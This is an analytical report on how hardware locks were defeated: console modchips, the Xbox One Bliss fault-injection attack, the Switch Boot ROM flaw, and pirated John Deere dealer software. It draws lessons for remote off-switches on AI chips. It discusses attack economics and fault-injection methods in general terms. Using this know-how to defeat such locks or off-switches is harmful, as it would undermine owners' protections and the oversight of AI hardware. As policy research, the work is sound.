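Steil's theory was that the single lock on the Xbox gave a shared target to people who otherwise had little in common: those who wanted Linux, homebrew and copied games. Sony had officially supported Linux on the PlayStation 2, so the Linux programmers left that console alone, and in 2005 Steil suggested that their absence had given Sony more time. A manufacturer could therefore weaken the opposition by giving hobbyists what they wanted.

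By 2010 Steil had gone further, arguing in a post that hobbyists had led the attacks on the earlier devices and that piracy was a side effect. Steil wrote that if Sony had kept OtherOS, the PlayStation 3 would have been "the first system to not get hacked".

The table counts against this stronger claim. Its entry for the PlayStation 2, which also had Linux, lists piracy as the attackers' aim. Pirates evidently broke the console's locks without the Linux programmers, even if it took them longer.

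Several readers rejected the whole account. One argued that members of piracy groups had written many of the supposed Linux hacks, and that homebrew gave them publicity and a defence against lawsuits. The same reader admitted developing a break for piracy and adding a token restriction on copied games as cover. An anonymous comment is weak evidence, although American prosecutors later made a similar allegation against a large modchip business. Another reader doubted that anyone could have developed PSJailbreak in the four months after Sony's April update. Its developers may have had longer, since the slim model had dropped Linux eleven months before the device appeared.

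Domke maintained that the initial break usually came from people with no interest in selling it, but conceded that PSJailbreak was an exception and that the PlayStation 2 probably was too. The work depends on luck, so a business has little reason to pay for it until someone has proved that a break is possible. Money was not always the obstacle, either. Domke put the equipment that Andrew Huang used to extract the first Xbox's secret key at under $200, though Huang was a doctoral student at MIT and had a good hardware laboratory. The argument about luck applies to businesses that need a return on each attempt. An AI developer or a government with thousands of disabled chips might well pay for several attempts that fail.

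fail0verflow's own experience makes awkward reading for the hobbyists' side. In fail0verflow's *Console Hacking 2015*, the group recalled that its work on the Wii had produced a large and creative homebrew community, and that pirates had benefited from it almost from the start. On the PlayStation 3 it published its methods and left the rest to others, and "for all practical purposes" the only people who used them were interested in piracy. Few people wanted Linux on the PlayStation 3 once they could have it again. The group later declined to release its exploits for the PlayStation 4 and published work on Linux instead. These were people who wanted homebrew to succeed, so their disappointment is more persuasive than a complaint from Sony would be.

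Both sides can be right, because the people who find a break are often not the people who use it. Hobbyists did much of the early research on consoles, although Schaefer, who is sympathetic to them, concluded that copied games seemed to be the main reason owners modified their machines. Permitting homebrew can keep some talented people from attacking a lock, but it does little to reduce demand for a break once someone else has found one. The same approach would be hard to apply to an off-switch on an AI chip. Sony could allow Linux and still protect its games, but using an off-switch stops the computing that the operator bought the chip to do.

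### From a break to a product

Hobbyists usually published their methods, and companies turned them into products that ordinary owners could buy. Schaefer, who interviewed people in this trade, reports that preparing a modchip for production cost up to $50,000 and that a typical run was at least 40,000 chips. Development and manufacturing could cost $25 per chip, and the maker sold each one for $28. At those prices a run of 40,000 made a profit of $120,000, so makers had to sell chips in large numbers.

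One producer sold between 300,000 and 400,000 modchips for the first Xbox, an estimated 35% of the market. If that estimate is right, all the producers together sold roughly a million. That total doesn't count owners who modified their consoles with software alone.

Modchip makers also made their chips easier to fit. The first Xbox modchips needed 31 soldered wires, while later ones needed nine. By about 2011, some Wii chips needed no soldering. Shops did much of the early fitting, but the console makers' lawyers forced many of them to stop. Teenagers then took over the work for pocket money, and a German website listed these young installers by region.

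Rivals, many of them in Asia, copied successful modchip designs without paying for the research. One modchip maker put a hologram on its packaging so that buyers could recognise the genuine product. Makers also locked their products with encryption, but competitors broke it.

The best figure for the share of consoles that owners unlocked comes from the Wii, whose security hackers broke within a month of its launch. fail0verflow ran the Homebrew Channel, a program that let owners start hobby software. In their slides, bushing and colleagues counted a million users at the end of 2010, about 1.4% of the 73 million consoles Nintendo had sold. They put the number of Wiis with a vulnerable start-up program at 30 million, or 41%, so most people who could have used the flaw never did.

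The true share of modified Wiis was higher, because the count leaves out people who only fitted a chip to play copied games. Nobody published a reliable total. In 2009 Microsoft barred 600,000 modified Xbox 360s from its online service, according to Schaefer, but that figure includes only the consoles it had detected. The ban was useful because it ran on Microsoft's own servers, where owners could not tamper with it. Some modchips for the first Xbox had already included a switch that let owners turn the chip off before connecting.

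Console makers may not have been willing to pay whatever an unbreakable lock would cost. Schaefer cites research which found that the chance to modify an Xbox influenced people's decision to buy one. A company that loses some game sales but gains customers has less reason to spend heavily on security. A government that relied on an off-switch would have no similar gain to offset the loss when operators removed it.

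### The Nintendo Switch

Nintendo launched the Switch in March 2017 with a processor made by Nvidia. In April 2018 the researcher Kate Temkin described a coding mistake in the chip's Boot ROM, the first program it runs at start-up. Nvidia could make small corrections to this program in the factory, but nobody could correct it once a console had shipped (SiliconANGLE, 2018). Every Switch sold up to then was permanently vulnerable to anyone with physical access to it.

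Nintendo could fix the flaw only in consoles it had not yet made. By July buyers were finding new units in which the flaw had been fixed. A forum user quoted in TechRadar's *Nintendo Switch hardware patch reportedly found in brand new units* put the number of older units at nearly 20 million. The new consoles came with an earlier version of the system software, which had other flaws, so they were secure only if their owners installed the update, according to Engadget's *Nintendo reportedly closes 'unpatchable' flaw in new Switch units* (2018). An owner who wanted to break the lock would not install it.

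A business called Team Xecuter had been working on the Switch since its launch, according to the US government's IPR Center (2022), which coordinates investigations of intellectual-property crime. Team Xecuter first sold a kit for the original consoles, then modchips that used fault injection for the revised ones. Repairing the Boot ROM had not ended the trade, but it had made the attack more laborious, because somebody now had to open each console and solder in a chip.

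### What prosecution achieved

For years, modchip sellers could not be sure whether they were breaking the law. Courts in Spain and Italy found PlayStation modchips lawful, while one in Belgium sided with Sony, according to SCL's *Game Over for Mod Chips?* (2004). The High Court of Australia ruled unanimously for Eddy Stevens, who had sold and fitted them. The court reasoned that Sony's lock did not stop anyone from copying a game and only made the copy useless, so the law on circumvention did not cover it.

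American law was stricter. In 2007 federal agents raided more than 30 locations connected with the trade and seized about 60,000 modchips. One Xbox modchip producer had sold at least five times that many. Schaefer found that many of the targeted websites kept operating, and that some of the supposed businesses were enthusiasts who modified consoles for people nearby. Civil suits sometimes worked better. Lik Sang, a Hong Kong shop that had been one of the largest distributors, stopped selling modchips after it lost one.

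The U.S. Department of Justice brought a more ambitious case against Team Xecuter. *Two Members of Notorious Videogame Piracy Group “Team Xecuter” in Custody* describes an organisation of more than a dozen people around the world, including developers, manufacturers and resellers, which sold devices for several consoles between 2013 and 2020. Prosecutors alleged that it used homebrew to disguise piracy. Customers had to buy a licence before its software would play pirated games, which a hobby project would be unlikely to require.

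Police arrested two of the alleged leaders abroad in September 2020. Gary Bowser, a Canadian who ran the group's websites, pleaded guilty the following year and received 40 months in prison in February 2022. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Public voice and principal salesperson for notorious videogame piracy group sentenced* estimated the industry's losses at more than $65 million. Official estimates in this field deserve caution, because Schaefer regarded the $250 billion a year that the government cited in 2007 as impossible to verify.

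Bowser agreed to pay Nintendo $4.5 million in restitution and another $10 million to settle a civil suit, according to Engadget's *Bowser sentenced to 40-month prison sentence for video game crimes*. A reseller, UberChips, had settled with Nintendo for $2 million in 2020. Prosecutors had sought a five-year sentence for Bowser as a warning to others. The defence replied that he was not the mastermind and that others had made the large profits, according to TorrentFreak's *Nintendo Hacker Gary Bowser 40 Months Prison Sentence* (2022).

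In January 2022 the IPR Center still listed the others, the Frenchman Max Louarn and Yuanning Chen of Shenzhen, China, as fugitives despite several attempts to arrest and extradite them. According to Nintendo Wire, Louarn later gave an interview to *Le Monde* in Avignon, where he was living freely.

The IPR Center said that the investigation and the seizure of websites had "effectively shut-down the number one producer of modchips". That seems partly right, since Team Xecuter's Switch chips did go out of production, but other manufacturers were already copying them. By March 2023 a copy cost about $70, roughly half its price a year earlier, and hobbyists had developed a replacement that cost less than $10 and worked on every model, according to Wololo's *Picofly* (2023). Buyers still had to solder it in or pay someone to do it. In Sacramento, a self-taught repairer named Adam offered that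 service as a side business, according to Comstock's *Inside California's Retro Video Game Modding Scene*.

Prosecution did frighten some developers. Wololo thought fear of Nintendo's lawyers explained why the replacement's early software was encrypted. One developer first published a version that would run Linux but would not start the homebrew system that made piracy easy, then relented after another forum member decrypted part of the code. These precautions probably delayed the cheap chip by weeks or months. Nobody knows how prices would have changed without the arrests, but they might have fallen anyway as more manufacturers copied the design.

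The threat of prison works best against people who need customers. Team Xecuter had to advertise, take payments and answer buyers' questions, and Bowser was exposed because he handled much of that contact. Someone who breaks a lock only on machines in their own building leaves far less for investigators to find. Even in the public trade, new sellers kept appearing. The year after Bowser left prison, someone was offering a new cartridge for playing copied Switch games. Bowser denied any part in it, according to Video Games Chronicle's *Jailed Nintendo hacker Gary Bowser denies link to new Switch flash cart*, and Nintendo later sued one of the shops that sold it.

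## The Xbox One, which held for over twelve years

Microsoft released the Xbox One on 22 November 2013, and nobody publicly took full control of one until March 2026. Most earlier consoles were hacked within about a year, so the Xbox One is the best evidence that a manufacturer can build a lock that lasts. The strength of that evidence depends on how hard people tried to break the lock.

### Designing for a hostile owner

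Tony Chen, a long-serving Microsoft engineer, moved to Xbox security in 2011 and worked with the chipmaker AMD on the new console, according to Microsoft's *Tony Chen*. He explained the design publicly in *Guarding Against Physical Attacks* (2019). He began by saying that manufacturers had tried to prevent piracy on more or less every console since the first Atari, and that hackers had modified every one of them to allow it.

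3mdeb's *Platform Security Summit 2019 impressions. Part 1* (2019), an attendee's account of the talk, compares securing the console to building a nuclear shelter on hostile territory while still letting anyone with the right key enter easily. The likely attacker is the console's owner, who may want to copy games or cheat online.

Microsoft trusted only the Xbox One's main chip, because its 28-nanometre features would cost an owner too much to alter. Owners can replace any part outside that chip with an imitation, so Microsoft trusted nothing that came from the flash storage, the hard disk, the disc drive or even the working memory. It also assumed that the attacker had exposed every pin of the main chip.

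According to 3mdeb, Microsoft aimed to make modifying an Xbox One cost more than ten games, or about $600, some twenty times the roughly $28 price of earlier modchips. The design did not try to stop attackers who would spend thousands of dollars on the tools that semiconductor companies use to analyse their own chips.

The $600 is the cost of applying a break to each console, excluding the cost of finding it, and is based entirely on what a player stands to gain. An operator would gain far more than the price of ten games by unlocking a disabled AI chip, so a designer following the same rule would have to make each unlock cost much more than $600.

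Chen knew of people willing to attempt attacks that the design did not cover. 3mdeb recounts a story from the talk about a group that bought several consoles and scraped the chip away layer by layer to map its defences. The account implies that the group succeeded, which seems to conflict with Chen's statement that no hacker had cracked the console for piracy or cheating. Both could be true if the group never used what it learned to run copied games.

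### Layers that Microsoft could replace

The Xbox One uses secure boot, in which a small security processor inside the main chip checks each stage of start-up. Several of its other protections address weaknesses that had broken the security of older consoles. The first Xbox, for example, exposed a secret key while sending it between two chips. On the Xbox One, each key is available only during the stage that needs it. After decrypting a game, the processor encrypts it again with a different key before putting it in memory, so someone who taps the memory learns little.

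The chip also contains fuses, tiny links that Microsoft can burn out and nobody can restore. They record which software versions are too old to run, which blocks the kind of downgrade that attackers had used to undo Sony's repair of the PlayStation 3.

According to RE//verse's *Hacking the Xbox One* (2026), the summary of the talk that finally described a full break, Microsoft protected each layer of software separately and tied it to keys that changed. Breaking one version therefore did not let anyone decrypt or run later updates and games. Microsoft could repair the flaw and have its servers turn away any console without the repair. An owner who kept the unrepaired version would have to give up new games and online play.

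Microsoft relied on this arrangement in July 2024, when two developers released a software attack on the Xbox One and its successors. De Meo reported in *Xbox Series X New Kernel Exploit Collateral Damage Released Online* that the attack gave control only of the area where apps run, which owners could already open with an official developer mode. Hobbyists copied some games that summer, but Microsoft soon patched the flaw, according to Xbox One Research's *A few things have happened since the last news recap* (2024). This could strictly count as the first break, ten years and eight months after the launch, though one of the attack's developers later said it was not a proper hack of the console.

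Microsoft could not replace the first program that the security processor runs, because it is part of the silicon. In *Microsoft's 'unhackable' Xbox One has been hacked by 'Bliss'*, a discussion that crtasm started on the programmers' forum Hacker News in March 2026, the commenter mike_hearn explained how Microsoft protected this program. The company wrote it in-house and kept it to about 19 kilobytes. It never leaked, so someone had to read it out of a chip with an electron microscope, and even then the code barely helped because it contained no bugs.

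Attackers had used fault injection on the Xbox 360, and Microsoft expected them to try it again. Microsoft added random pauses to the start-up program, so that an attacker could not easily tell what the chip was doing at a given moment, and turned off the signals engineers normally use to follow a start-up. The program also checked that no step had been skipped. Parts of it ran in separate compartments, which limited what an attacker could control after causing an error in one.

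### One chance in ten thousand

Markus Gaasedelen, a security researcher, showed how to get past these defences at the RE//verse conference in Orlando in March 2026. His attack, which he named Bliss, disturbs the chip's power supply to cause errors. It needs two errors in the same start-up, one to remove a protection and another to take control. Each occurred in about 1% of attempts, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One*.

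In 10,000 attempts, the first mistake would happen about 100 times, or 1% of the time. The second would follow in about 1% of those 100 cases, so both would happen about once. This assumes that the second 1% is the chance of success once the first mistake has happened.

Ten thousand attempts is an average, so an attacker may need more or fewer. The chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − 0.9999<sup>*n*</sup>, or about 63% after 10,000 attempts and 95% after 30,000. A machine can make far more attempts than a person pressing a power button, because it can restart a console all day. At one second per attempt (a speed chosen only for illustration), 10,000 attempts would take less than three hours.

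Those odds apply only after the attacker has found the right timing, and Semiconductor Engineering reports that the search took millions of runs. A disturbance at the wrong moment almost never works, but one at the right moment also fails 99 times out of 100, so a single failure reveals almost nothing about the timing. An attacker would need about 300 failures to be 95% confident that a particular timing was wrong, since 0.99<sup>300</sup> is about 0.05. If there were 10,000 timings to test (an invented number), testing them all would take three million attempts for one of the two mistakes. Microsoft's random pauses made the search harder still, because the same timing could catch the chip at a different point in each start-up.

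TechSpot reported that Gaasedelen also had to build his own instruments to infer what was happening inside the chip. Nearly all this effort went into finding a working attack. Someone repeating it would start from known timings, though each console might need some adjustment.

### What the break did not reach

*Microsoft Xbox One Hacked* (Schneier, 2026) reports that, according to Gaasedelen, the attack cannot be patched because the flaw is in the silicon. The attack lets an owner run unapproved code at every level of the console and decrypt its games and firmware.

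But Microsoft had already changed the silicon in later consoles. Kotaku reported that the attack worked only on the original Xbox One, not the Xbox One S. Commenters on Hacker News who had watched the talk said the chip had further protection against faults, which Microsoft apparently had not finished testing when it shipped the first units. Gaasedelen suspected that Microsoft had turned this protection on in later models. The flaw affected a single early version of the hardware, unlike the iPhone's Boot ROM flaw, which affected several years of models.

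The attack also needs physical work on each console, and KitGuru stressed that ordinary owners would not find it easy. TechSpot mentioned speculation that someone might build it into a modchip. Microsoft's $600 target might then not hold for the 2013 model, because hobbyists got the price of a Switch modchip below $10. mike_hearn thought a modchip was possible but pointed out that Microsoft's servers could still identify a 2013 console and treat it as suspect.

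There may be too few customers to make such a chip worth selling. The lock had protected Microsoft's game sales on the Xbox One for as long as they mattered. By 2026 newer consoles had largely replaced it, so a break could do little harm to those sales.

### Did hackers fail, or did they not care?

Microsoft had given hobbyists a legal way to run their own programs, known as homebrew. Anyone could register as a developer and switch an ordinary Xbox One into developer mode, which ran homebrew and emulators (programs that imitate older consoles) but not copied Xbox One games. Hackers had asked for something like this years earlier. Andrew Huang, who extracted the first Xbox's secret key, described the request in *Bluehat07 @ Microsoft*, writing as bunnie (2007). He, Felix Domke and Michael Steil had visited the company and urged its security architects to separate the protection against piracy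 from the rule against unapproved software. Huang warned that otherwise hackers would attack every new generation of console until they could run homebrew.

Developer mode put Steil's theory about hobbyists into practice. One commenter on Hacker News recalled a Microsoft developer saying that the company had meant to separate hobbyists from pirates. The mode annoyed some hobbyists because it limited how much memory their programs could use and did not work on consoles that Microsoft had banned from its online service. One user said they would rather have a hack for those reasons. Developer mode probably removed part of skilled hobbyists' motive to hack the console, but it offered nothing to people who wanted free games.

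Pirates had a different reason to leave the Xbox One alone. 3DTested's *Microsoft’s ‘unhackable’ Xbox One has been hacked by 'Bliss'*, a copy of a Tom's Hardware article, noted that most of the console's games were available in better quality on PCs. Pirates could copy them there instead. The PlayStation 4 also outsold the Xbox One two to one, according to Kotaku, so a modchip maker would have had a smaller market than on the PlayStation.

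Defenders of Microsoft's engineers regard all this as an excuse. An anonymous commenter on Hacker News insisted, without giving details, that the people who had broken the Xbox 360 badly wanted to break its successor and "were just outgunned". Praise from inside Microsoft is no better evidence. OpenCritic's *The Xbox One, Once Dubbed Microsoft’s “Most Secure Product Ever”* quotes Dave Weston, the company's director of operating system security, as saying that the console was the most secure product it had ever made. Gaasedelen had less reason to flatter the company, and he said that "some kind of iron curtain came down" on Xbox security in 2013, according to Windows Report's *Xbox One Security Streak Broken After Console Reportedly Hacked* (2026).

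The PlayStation 4 should settle the question, because it belonged to the same generation and also had an AMD processor. fail0verflow had Linux running on it by the end of 2015, about two years after its launch, and Kotaku says that people considered it jailbroken by 2016. Yet in a 2019 talk, Chen said that nobody had cracked either it or the Xbox One for piracy. That is hard to reconcile with the earlier reports, unless Chen meant only consoles running Sony's latest software.

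The two consoles differed in more than their locks. The PlayStation 4 had about twice as many owners and more games that people could not play elsewhere, and Sony didn't let owners run their own code. The fact that it was broken early therefore fits all three explanations. fail0verflow's opinion is more useful than the date of the break, since the group had seen the PlayStation 4's defences from the inside. In its slides, the group called the security "crappy enough" that other people would not need its help to break it.

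Gaasedelen's attack is the strongest evidence that good engineering helped the Xbox One last so long. He had to attack a tiny program with no known bugs, on the oldest version of the chip, and even then he needed two unlikely errors in a row. If the console had lasted only because nobody bothered with it, the first determined expert should have found an easy way in.

The same lock might not have lasted twelve years if breaking it had offered a bigger reward. Attackers knew about voltage faults long before 2013, and there is no obvious reason Gaasedelen's method had to wait until 2026. Several well-paid teams working from launch day might have found it years sooner. The engineering explains why nobody broke the lock quickly, but the small reward probably accounts for some of the delay after that.

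Efforts to break a console's locks can grow quickly once people have a motive. *In the Age of Jailbroken Consoles* (Barr, 2026) reports that attempts to jailbreak the PlayStation 5 surged after Sony said it would stop making discs for new games by 2028. Xbox attracted less anger, partly because it was letting players turn their discs into digital licences.

Attackers also now have AI tools that they lacked for most of the Xbox One's life. In a Hacker News discussion in March 2026, one admirer of modern console security predicted that the Nintendo Switch 2 would still be uncracked in 2035. By October, hackers had jailbroken it with help from Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. Mirchandani (2026) cautioned in *Nintendo Switch 2 jailbreak breakthrough shows what AI can do* that ordinary owners could not yet do it with one click.

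## Software locks on tractors and combines

A games console's lock limits what the machine will run from the start, but a tractor's owner may not notice its lock for years, until a part fails and the machine won't accept the repair without the manufacturer's software. John Deere, the largest maker of farm equipment in the United States, long reserved the full version of that software for its dealers. Some farmers used pirated copies, but most owners had no legal way to do the same repairs until lawsuits put pressure on Deere.

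### What the dealer's software controls

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition law, sued Deere in January 2025, and its *Complaint* (2025) contains the best public description of the lock. According to the complaint, a large tractor or combine harvester can contain more than 20 small computers, called controllers, which run many functions that were mechanical on older machines. When a controller detects a problem, it reports a fault code. A technician uses the code to trace the fault, makes the repair and then clears the code.

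Some repairs also require what repairers call parts pairing. Replacement controllers, and certain replacement sensors and valves, do not work until a technician installs software for them from Deere's server. The technician cannot read or change this software. A farmer can therefore buy the right part, fit it correctly and still have to call the dealer. Dealers also use their software to authorize a restart after a derate, an automatic cut in engine power that follows some emissions faults.

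Deere calls the dealers' program Service ADVISOR. In 2017 it began offering farmers a weaker version, Customer Service ADVISOR. The table compares the two as the FTC described them in 2025.

| | Dealers' version | Customers' version |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic information | Full | Limited |
| Tests and calibrations | All | Some |
| Reprogramming controllers and pairing parts | Yes | No |
| Deere's database of known faults, and its help desk | Yes | No |
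| Price | Not public | $3,160 for the first year, then $2,560 a year |

Bosch and other companies sold diagnostic tools of their own, but none of these could reprogram Deere's controllers or clear every fault code.

In a document on the website of North Carolina's legislature, John Deere said that under 2% of repairs need reprogramming, and that only about 25 of the 5,000 or more parts in its latest combine required it. But if each repair had a 2% chance of needing the dealer's software, a large farm that made 50 repairs in a year would have a 64% chance of needing it at least once.

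Farmers also could not tell in advance which repairs would need a dealer. A Deere witness told the FTC that the company had no guide to which fault codes a customer could resolve alone, and that compiling one would take engineers sixteen hours for each model. The FTC argued that this uncertainty sent farmers to dealers even for jobs they could have done themselves.

The two sides also disagreed about why the lock existed. John Deere's *Supporting Our Customers' Right to Safely Repair Their Equipment* defends the company's opposition to changes in its software on grounds including safety, emissions rules and data security. The FTC pointed to a financial motive. Dealers almost always fit Deere's own parts, which cost more than generic ones, so Deere earned more when a dealer did the repair. Both motives could be real, but pairing a genuine new part does not require changing Deere's software,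 so Deere's objection to modified software does little to explain why farmers could not pair parts themselves.

### The cost of waiting at harvest

In 2024 Deere's dealers generally charged $130 to $200 an hour, according to the FTC, and for work on the farm they usually charged for the technician's travel time too. At $200 an hour, four hours of work and two hours of driving would cost $1,200 before parts. Independent mechanics almost always charged substantially less.

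Waiting for a dealer can cost a farmer far more than the repair. Farmers use combines only during the harvest, when the weather may allow just a few good days, and the FTC alleged that they often could not get a dealer in time. The cost of a delay depends on the crop and the weather. If a farmer had $500,000 of unharvested grain and lost 1% of its value each day (both numbers are invented), a three-day wait would cost about $15,000, more than twelve times the dealer's $1,200 bill.

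Deere's lock could leave a machine worth hundreds of thousands of dollars idle in the one month of the year when its owner needed it. A farmer in that position would save money by paying several thousand dollars for a way past the lock, even if they used it only once, so the lock was worth defeating even for people with no interest in hacking. By comparison, Nvidia's mining limit took a share of a miner's daily income, and a console's lock kept players from getting free games.

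### Leaked copies of the dealer's tool

From about 2017, reports described American farmers buying pirated Deere software online, much of it from Ukraine. Techdirt's *No, Software-Bricked Tractors Thwarting Russian Looters Is Not A Sign* quotes one of these reports, which described farmers across the heartland using firmware "cracked in Eastern Europe". According to *Remote bricking of Ukrainian tractors raises agriculture security concerns* (2022), sellers offered diagnostic programs, the files dealers install on controllers, and the software that connects a computer to the machine.

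Farmers defeated these locks with a leaked dealer service tool, as owners partly did on the PlayStation 3. The tractor had no way to check whether a dealer or a farmer was running the program.

Pirated copies defeated only part of the lock. Deere's genuine tool downloads each controller's software from the company's server, which is presumably why sellers traded those files as well as the program. A new model needs new files, so a pirated collection goes out of date unless somebody keeps copying from a real dealer's account. Buyers of a pirated copy also couldn't ask Deere's engineers for help with a difficult fault.

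Deere's lock is hard to compare with the others on time to first break, because the public version of the FTC's complaint redacts the year Deere developed the dealers' tool. The leaked software was itself a packaged tool, since a farmer needed little more skill to use it than a dealer's technician did.

Nobody knows what share of the fleet was hacked either. *Hacker Gains Access To Tractor Diagnostics With New John Deere Jailbreak* (Day, 2022) called such hacks popular, but the German broadcaster DW reported only that "some" American farmers used pirated software. In 2025 the FTC alleged that Deere's dealers had 100% of the market for repairs that required the full tool. This suggests that piracy had not grown into a business that competed openly with dealers, since independent mechanics would have had to advertise the service and risk legal trouble. However, the FTC had reason to make Deere's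 monopoly look complete, and the 100% figure can't have been literally true if farmers were doing some of those repairs with pirated software.

### Sick Codes and the two displays

In August 2022, a hacker known as Sick Codes showed at DEF CON, a security conference in Las Vegas, that he had taken full control of two Deere displays, the touchscreen computers in tractor cabs. The two models, the 2630 and the 4240, were among the company's most widely used. He proved his control by running a farm-themed version of the 1993 video game *Doom* on one of them.

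Sick Codes first got the displays to treat him as an authorised dealer, which gave him access to detailed diagnostic records meant for dealers. To get further, he had to alter the displays' circuit boards. The trade magazine Farm Equipment reported that the work took months of trial and error.

Deere replied that the attack had required "invasive/persistent physical access", taking the product apart, and reverse-engineering its software. It said the attack had put no customer's equipment or data at risk. The company told *Wired* magazine that it "embraces the broader ethical hacking community", according to The Conversation (2022). The month before, it had invited 20 college students to look for weaknesses in a tractor.

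That reply might reassure farmers worried about remote attackers, but a lock on repairs has to hold against the tractor's owner, who can take the display apart. Sick Codes had said he wanted to show farmers that they could take control of their equipment.

There is little sign that the demonstration enabled farmers to repair their machines without Deere, although The Conversation described it that way. Sick Codes said that someone could build a simpler tool from the flaws he had found, but no such product seems to have reached farmers. Few of them would want to risk ruining an expensive display by opening it at harvest time, especially when they could buy pirated dealer software that needed no work on circuit boards. Deere could also fix the flaws in later hardware, as Day expected it to. It had already fixed some of the other flaws in its systems that Sick Codes presented in 2021.

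In a complaint filed 29 months after Sick Codes's demonstration, the FTC still described Deere's full tool as the only one that could do every repair. Sick Codes had really broken the lock, but the break opened almost none of the machines in use, as with the laboratory's break of the invented irrigation pump A.

### The machines taken from Melitopol

Russian forces occupied the Ukrainian city of Melitopol in early March 2022. Over the following weeks, soldiers emptied a John Deere dealership there, taking 27 machines worth nearly $5 million, including combines priced at $300,000 each. Fylyppov and Lister reported for CNN in *Russians plunder $5M farm vehicles from Ukraine* that some of the machines went to a nearby village and others more than 700 miles to Chechnya, in southern Russia. People in Ukraine tracked the machines through their satellite positioning equipment. When the thieves tried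 to start the combines in Chechnya, they found that someone had locked them remotely.

This is a rare public example of a kill signal, a command that stops a device that would otherwise keep running, being used against a hostile operator. The evidence is thin. CNN's account of the lock came from one unnamed contact in Melitopol, who spoke specifically about the combines. Later reports that all 27 machines had stopped working went beyond what the contact said. Vaderstad, a Swedish manufacturer whose machines were among those stolen, gave the account some support. According to DW, the company commented on Facebook, where the dealership had described the thefts, that the machines had been locked remotely.

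The type of lock is also unclear. DW described anti-theft devices, which many manufacturers now fit. In *About those kill-switched Ukrainian tractors*, Doctorow (2022) traced the kill switch to the locks that stop farmers from fitting their own parts. The two explanations may overlap, but a device that can block a new part cannot necessarily receive a command to stop.

Little has been reported about attempts to revive the machines. CNN's contact said that the thieves seemed to have found "consultants in Russia who are trying to bypass the protection", and that the thieves could still make some money by selling the combines for spare parts. Some experts told reporters that the software could be hacked. No later report seems to establish whether the consultants existed or, if they did, whether they succeeded.

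The evidence that the lock held therefore covers less than two months, from the start of the occupation to CNN's report at the beginning of May. The lack of later reports is weak evidence either way, because thieves who got a stolen combine running would have no reason to announce it. The machines were worth an average of about $185,000 each, enough to pay for a good deal of expert help. Pirated Deere software was already on sale in Ukraine, although whether it could undo a remote lock is not publicly known. But the thieves appear to have been looters, and CNN's contact described rival groups of troops who came at different times of day, so even if they failed, that would reveal little about how the lock would fare against a better-organised operator.

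The command also reached the machines under favourable conditions. They apparently still had a working communications link, and the soldiers do not seem to have expected the command. A thief who knows the story would know to cut a modern combine's communications first.

Doctorow saw the episode as a danger as well as a success. If a technician can stop a tractor anywhere in the world, he argued, so can anyone who hacks or blackmails that technician, and Russia had skilled hackers who had attacked Ukrainian infrastructure before. John Fulton, a professor of agricultural engineering at Ohio State University, was less worried. He thought attackers would have to break into a large manufacturer and then still go from farm to farm, an inefficient way to damage a country's agriculture. His argument holds only if the manufacturer's system cannot send a command to many machines at once, and Deere's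 public statements do not make clear whether it can. An off-switch for AI chips would raise the same concern, because the ability to stop many chips quickly would make it most useful in a crisis.

### Permission to break the lock

Farmers who used pirated software at home faced a legal problem as well as a technical one, because the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act restricts bypassing locks on copyrighted software, even in a machine the user owns. Deere argued that farmers had no right to access its code.

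In 2015 the US Copyright Office approved an exemption for vehicles, including farm machines. It let the "authorised owner" get past a lock when this was necessary to diagnose, repair or lawfully modify the vehicle. Campaigners for a "right to repair", meaning laws requiring manufacturers to share repair tools, considered the exemption too narrow. The 2015 wording mentioned the owner but not a mechanic the owner might hire.

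The exemption also left the lock as strong as before. It protected farmers who got past the lock, but it did not require Deere to supply the software or explain how it worked. Most farmers can't reverse-engineer a controller, so they still depended on leaks from others.

The campaigners therefore wanted laws that would put the duty on the manufacturer. A trade association to which Deere belongs responded with a promise in 2018, and Deere made its own in a 2023 memorandum with the American Farm Bureau Federation, the country's main farmers' lobby. iFixit's *Deere Promised Farmers the Right to Repair* welcomed the company's biggest concession so far but noted that in return the federation would encourage its state branches not to promote repair laws. The FTC later accused Deere of using the memorandum to "stymie" those laws, as 404 Media's *FTC Sues John Deere Over Its Repair Monopoly* reported.

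In 2023, Colorado passed a law requiring makers of farm equipment to give owners and independent mechanics the software and tools for repairs. According to the FTC, Deere went on offering Coloradans the same limited tool as everyone else, so the law changed little, at least in its first year and a half.

### The two settlements of 2026

The FTC, Illinois and Minnesota sued Deere on 15 January 2025, and three more states joined later. Deere called the claims baseless. It complained that the regulator had sued "on the eve of a change in administration", according to DTN Progressive Farmer's *John Deere Fires Back at FTC Lawsuit* (2025), and said the case punished innovation. It also argued that it could not monopolise repairs because independent dealers carried them out.

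A separate class action by farmers was settled first. In April 2026 Deere agreed to pay $99 million to customers who had paid its dealers for repairs to large equipment since January 2018, without admitting wrongdoing. Tsai (2026), in *John Deere Right-to-Repair Settlement*, quotes a report that farmers would recover between 26% and 53% of their overcharges, far above the usual 5% to 15%. If those percentages refer to the whole fund, the estimated overcharges were between about $187 million and $381 million. This estimate excludes crops lost while farmers waited for repairs.

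Deere also promised in that settlement to provide digital repair tools for ten years. The settlement still needed the court's final approval, according to RFD-TV's *Deere & Co. Reaches $99 Million “Right to Repair” Settlement*. By early July, some people were opposing the deal.

On 8 July 2026 the FTC announced its own settlement, also for ten years. Raza (2026), in *John Deere owners will get the right to repair their own equipment*, reported that Deere would pay the five states $1 million towards their costs. The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2026) mainly requires Deere to offer owners and independent mechanics in the United States the same repair functions that its dealers have, including clearing fault codes, pairing new parts and restarting a machine after an emissions shutdown. Deere agreed to comply while it waited for the judge's approval, and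 the FTC's *Federal Trade Commission v. Deere & Company* still listed the case as pending in late July.

In 2025, before it settled, Deere launched PRO Service, a subscription tool that lets owners reprogram controllers. A year later the tool had about a thousand daily users, according to a *Wired* article that Tsai quotes, and Deere was struggling to make customers aware of it. Low use could mean that farmers rarely need these functions, as Deere had always said, but daily users are a poor measure of demand because a farmer might need such a tool only a few times a year.

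*Deere Settlement Is a Win for the Right to Repair* (Lipton, 2026) reported that critics questioned why the Trump administration had settled the FTC's case against Deere instead of taking it to trial. A trial might have produced a ruling that Deere had broken the law, whereas in the settlement Deere neither admits nor denies the claims. Ferguson (2026), the FTC's chairman, preferred a settlement. He had voted against filing the suit because it interrupted settlement talks, which he thought could have helped farmers sooner. The headline *Deere's FTC Settlement Not a 'Decisive Loss'* suggests that others did not see the outcome as a clear defeat for Deere.

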